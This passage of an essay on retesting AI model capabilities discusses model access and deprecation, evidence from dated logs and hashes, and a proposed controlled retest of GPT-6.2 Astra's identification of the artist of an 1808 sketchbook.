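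The study also shows why it helps to mix questions with different answers. Its first draft used only prime numbers and reported that accuracy fell from 98 to 2 percent, because the June version nearly always answered that a number wasn't prime. A retest that used only false conjectures could be similarly misleading, because a model that tries to refute everything would score very well.

Chen and colleagues could make the comparison because OpenAI still offered both dated versions to developers. Chat apps are less suitable for retests because the company can change the model, its hidden instructions and its tools without telling users. Testers should use a dated version through the developer interface where they can, and record the settings. Models that anyone can download, such as GPT-OSS-20b, are easiest to retest because nobody can change or withdraw a saved copy.

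Models can also become unavailable to the public. Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*, reports that on June 26, 2026, Fable 5 was still unavailable to the public because of a US government export-control directive. OpenAI released Sol the same day, but only to selected partners, so an independent researcher who wanted to compare the two models that week could not have used either. Fable 5 later became available again, but a retest can become impossible if a company permanently retires a model.

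In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, from November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the parameters of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists, as well as those of models it uses significantly inside the company from then on. The promise does not give outsiders a right to run those models, although Anthropic said it was looking into keeping some of them available after retirement. OpenAI announces in advance when it will shut down a model for developers, which gives testers time to finish a retest but doesn't help someone who thinks of one a year later.

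A fair retest needs the earlier model's original settings, tools and harness as well as its preserved parameters. Companies could keep these together and run retired models for outside testers on request. The testers would also have to be free to publish their findings. METR evaluated Sol before its release under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post. Those terms may be reasonable for an unreleased model, but a retest is less convincing if the company can withhold a result that makes its new model look less impressive.

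The company that developed the models is in the best position to run a retest. It has both models, knows exactly what setup the new one used, and can test the old one before the solution is public. If OpenAI had run GPT-5.5 on the unit distance problem 300 times before May 20 and published the results, much of the argument would never have started.

### Evidence from before the announcement

A dated log can show that an old model solved a problem before anyone announced a solution. The user couldn't have copied the answer or known that one existed, so such a log would be stronger evidence than any later retest. It would still need to include the whole conversation, because the user might have supplied important ideas.

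Failures in old logs are also useful, because the argument from failed searches depends on how many serious attempts were made, and that number is unknown. Without any extra computing, OpenAI could search its records from GPT-5.5's first 27 days for attempts at the conjecture and publish a count that doesn't reveal who made them. If there were three hundred serious, independent attempts and all failed, the success rate would probably be no higher than about 1 percent.

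The count should separate attempts to prove the conjecture from attempts to refute it, and experts should check any claimed disproofs.

People who don't want to reveal unfinished work can prove when they did it. They can publish a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from a file, and release the file later. Anyone can then recompute the hash and confirm that the file has not changed since the hash was published.

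### The artist of an 1808 sketchbook

In late October 2026 the Canadian historian Mark Humphries began testing GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI had not yet released. In *GPT 6.2 Astra Solves a Historical Mystery*, Humphries (2026) describes giving it a problem he expected to be impossible. Yale University owns an anonymous sketchbook of an 1808 journey from Montreal to Fort William, a fur-trading post on Lake Superior, and back. Humphries had spent many hours over several years trying to identify the artist. With very little prompting, Astra named an artist in 22 minutes.

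Radar Digital's *GPT-6.2 Astra identifies author of 1808 album in 22 minutes* (2026) retraces the argument. Joseph Frobisher, a Montreal fur trader, recorded in his diary that the Viscount of Chabot, a French aristocrat who had served in the British Army, left for the interior on June 6, 1808. The dates and route fit the sketchbook. Astra then found a footnote in a 2014 doctoral thesis that mentioned Chabot's own diary of the journey, and recommended checking the diary. Humphries ordered copies from the archives. The handwriting matched, and Chabot wrote on June 18 that he had sketched Fort St. Joseph, from the same viewpoint as a drawing in the book.

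Was GPT-6.2 Astra the first model that could have done this impressive research? The published accounts describe these runs.

| Model | Runs on the sketchbook | Named Chabot | Found his diary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, before release | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1 | Yes | No |
| Any earlier model | None reported | – | – |

Fable 5.2 took about 35 minutes. It came out in the same month as Astra, so its result shows that Astra's ability wasn't unique but is little evidence about earlier models. Fable 5.2 succeeded if the task was to name the artist, but not if it was to find proof. One run of each model isn't enough to show that Astra is better at finding proof, because if both models found the diary half the time, only one of them would find it in half of all such comparisons.

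Humphries compared Astra with older models on another task, correcting 8,002 rows of a transcribed account book against 353 images. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5 had both tried this before, and neither did it as thoroughly or as well. That suggests the new model is better at long, careful work, but it doesn't show that the older ones would have missed Chabot.

There is some reason to think earlier models could have come close. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in January that Google's Gemini had explained some puzzling old annotations by connecting them to medieval ways of dating biblical events, though it misread a few numbers. But explaining annotations doesn't require searching for an obscure diary, which was the hardest part of the sketchbook problem.

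Humphries also tried puzzles other than the sketchbook. Ammon News' *OpenAI’s latest model cracked a historical mystery* reports that Astra offered only qualified guesses about who wrote some other documents. Its success rate on this kind of problem is therefore lower than one famous success suggests, and a retest should include the documents on which it failed.

Contamination probably doesn't explain the original result. In *The Implications of Fast History*, Humphries (2026) reports that a museum curator, Abe Zettek, contacted him after reading his first post. Zettek and a colleague, Shawn Patterson, had identified Chabot two years earlier while preparing an exhibit, and Zettek later found the diary too. They had not put their findings online, so Astra is unlikely to have seen them. Their work independently supports the identification. Humphries had written that a human would be unlikely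 to replicate what Astra did, but Zettek and Patterson had already done it.

A retest is now harder because the answer is widely available online and the task requires searching. Testers would need a search tool that returns only pages from before November 24, 2026, the date of Humphries's first post. They should also record every page the model opens and discard any run in which it opens a later one. An older model with a fixed, dated version would not have the answer in its parameters.

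With that tool, testers could give the sketchbook to GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5, with GPT-5 as an even older control. They should also rerun GPT-6.2 Astra, since the released version may differ from the one Humphries used. Twenty runs of each model would make 120 runs, or 70 hours at 35 minutes each, though many could run at once. For each run, judges could record separately whether the model named Chabot, gave evidence that he made the journey, and found his diary.

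Thousands of people travelled this route in the early nineteenth century, so a blind guess would almost never be right. But a model that finds Frobisher's diary can guess much more easily, because the diary names only two companions, William McGillivray and William McKay. A random choice among the three men would be right a third of the time. Finding Chabot's diary is therefore much better evidence of skill than naming him.

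Testers could first hint that online sources are enough to identify the artist, then point to Frobisher's diary, and finally name Chabot and ask for proof. For a false hint, they could say that researchers have identified the artist as McKay. A compliant model could build a plausible case for McKay, because he left with Chabot and the dates would fit him too. A careful model would notice that the sketchbook opens with the coast of Newfoundland seen from a ship, which suggests the artist had just crossed the Atlantic, and would request a sample of McKay's handwriting.

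Even a complete retest would cover only one sketchbook. Zettek and Patterson's unpublished discovery suggests a way to test the broader ability. Museum and archive staff have probably solved many such puzzles without putting the answers online. If curators supplied 30 of these puzzles and kept the answers private, testers could give them to old and new models and allow ordinary web search, with no risk that the models would find the answers online.
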